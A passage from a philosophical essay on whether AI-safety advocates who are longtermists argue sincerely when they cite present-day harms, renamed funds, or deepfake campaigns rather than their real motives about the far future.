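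A critic can answer that less sincere people could use Vanessa's sincerity. An organisation run by longtermists could send her to every interview, and viewers would hear her honestly give a reason that wasn't the basis for the organisation's spending. That would be a fair complaint against the organisation. Vanessa can't confess to a motive she doesn't have, but if she speaks for an employer, she should describe its aims accurately as well as her own.

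A longtermist who believes that present lives and the far future are both reasons to work on AI safety, and that either is enough, can appeal to Schwartzman's judge. He tells the truth and gives his listener a reason that would justify the choice on its own. The critic's best reply is that the longtermist is poorly placed to assess whether present lives are enough. He already wants people to work on AI for the sake of the future, so he has an incentive to accept generous estimates of what the work achieves for the living. He may never notice that the estimates are too generous, because he would make the same choice either way.

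That is a good reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't make him insincere. How much more he should say depends on what he wants from the listener. If he wants her to sign a petition for safety tests, his hopes for the far future hardly matter. If he wants her to spend her career at his organisation, she should know that he might later move it from preventing extinction to protecting digital minds, as Zabel could imagine wanting to do, and he can tell her this in a sentence at the interview.

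The charge is strongest against a longtermist who cites only present lives but thinks they are not enough to justify what he is asking for. He believes that AI might kill his listener, but not that this danger alone is reason enough for her to do what he asks. *Motive Matters* describes someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and would otherwise oppose it less strongly or not at all. Concern for future people is a far better motive, but the longtermist has the same problem if his public argument has no influence on his own choice.

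His silence can also keep his recruit from correcting a mistake. Barnes pointed out that if the case for reducing catastrophic risks depends on longtermism, and longtermism is false, people who want to do the most good should switch to helping those alive today. A recruit who has heard only about the danger to herself won't know to switch, even if she reads a convincing refutation of longtermism, because she may not realise that it bears on her job.

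The best defence is that an argument can be sound even if the person making it doesn't think so. Schwartzman discusses the same point about judges, whose rulings may be well reasoned even if they don't believe the reasons they give. If the longtermist has underestimated what AI safety work can do, he might persuade his listener to make the choice that is best for living people. But that would be luck, since he was trying to get her to do something he thought her reasons didn't support.

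His position is better if he and the listener disagree about morality rather than about the numbers. Suppose he thinks that, leaving future people aside, money does the most good when spent on farmed chickens, while the listener cares only about humans. If he also thinks AI safety is the best way to protect living humans, he can use conjecture, telling her that his own reasons are different but that her values also favour AI safety. If he thinks malaria nets would serve her values better, he cannot honestly use those values to persuade her. Muehlhauser had doubts of this kind in 2022, but he aired them on Twitter rather than concealing them.

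Suppose a fund replaces "longtermism" in its name with "global catastrophic risks" but keeps choosing grants by their effect on the far future. Its managers can defend the change with Sebo's comparison. If members of a string theory club spend their evenings looking at planets, "astronomy club" is a better name. Most of the fund's donors want to know which dangers it works on, and they can learn that from the new name.

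The critic answers that the members still use string theory to decide which planets to look at. A donor who wants to protect her family might choose the fund for its new name and then pay for a refuge that would save almost nobody now alive. Extinction is a global catastrophe, so the name isn't false, but she would probably have given elsewhere if she had known how the managers choose. Their criteria are too long for a name, but the donation page has room for them. In reply to Barnes, Stephen Clare also suggested talking about "caring for future generations", which he found warmer than "longtermism". That phrase would tell donors that the fund counts future people, even if they don't know the philosophy.

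Campaigns against present harms raise a different problem, because the undisclosed reason may be fear of what powerful AI could do to people alive today. An advocate might campaign against deepfakes or for child safety mainly to get rules that would later help control powerful AI. He can reply that the harm is real and the law would reduce it. Members of political coalitions often support the same policy for different reasons. A doctor might want a bypass for cleaner air and a shopkeeper for a quieter street, and neither has to tell the other his reason.

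The critic can reply that the doctor and the shopkeeper want the same road, whereas a campaigner who cares mainly about superintelligence may draft the deepfake law differently, exaggerate the harm to get it passed, or abandon the victims once a more useful issue comes along. Habryka accused ControlAI of exaggerating. Under Schwartzman's rule, campaigners could offer deepfakes as their reason for heavy regulation only if they believed the harm to victims was enough to justify it, which Habryka does not.

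Suppose a victim of deepfake pornography is deciding whether to lend her name to the campaign. She could ask its leaders whether they would still want this exact law if it affected only deepfakes. If they would, she loses little by not hearing about superintelligence, though she might still prefer to know. If they wouldn't, they should tell her before she agrees, because they would be using her story to win support for something else.
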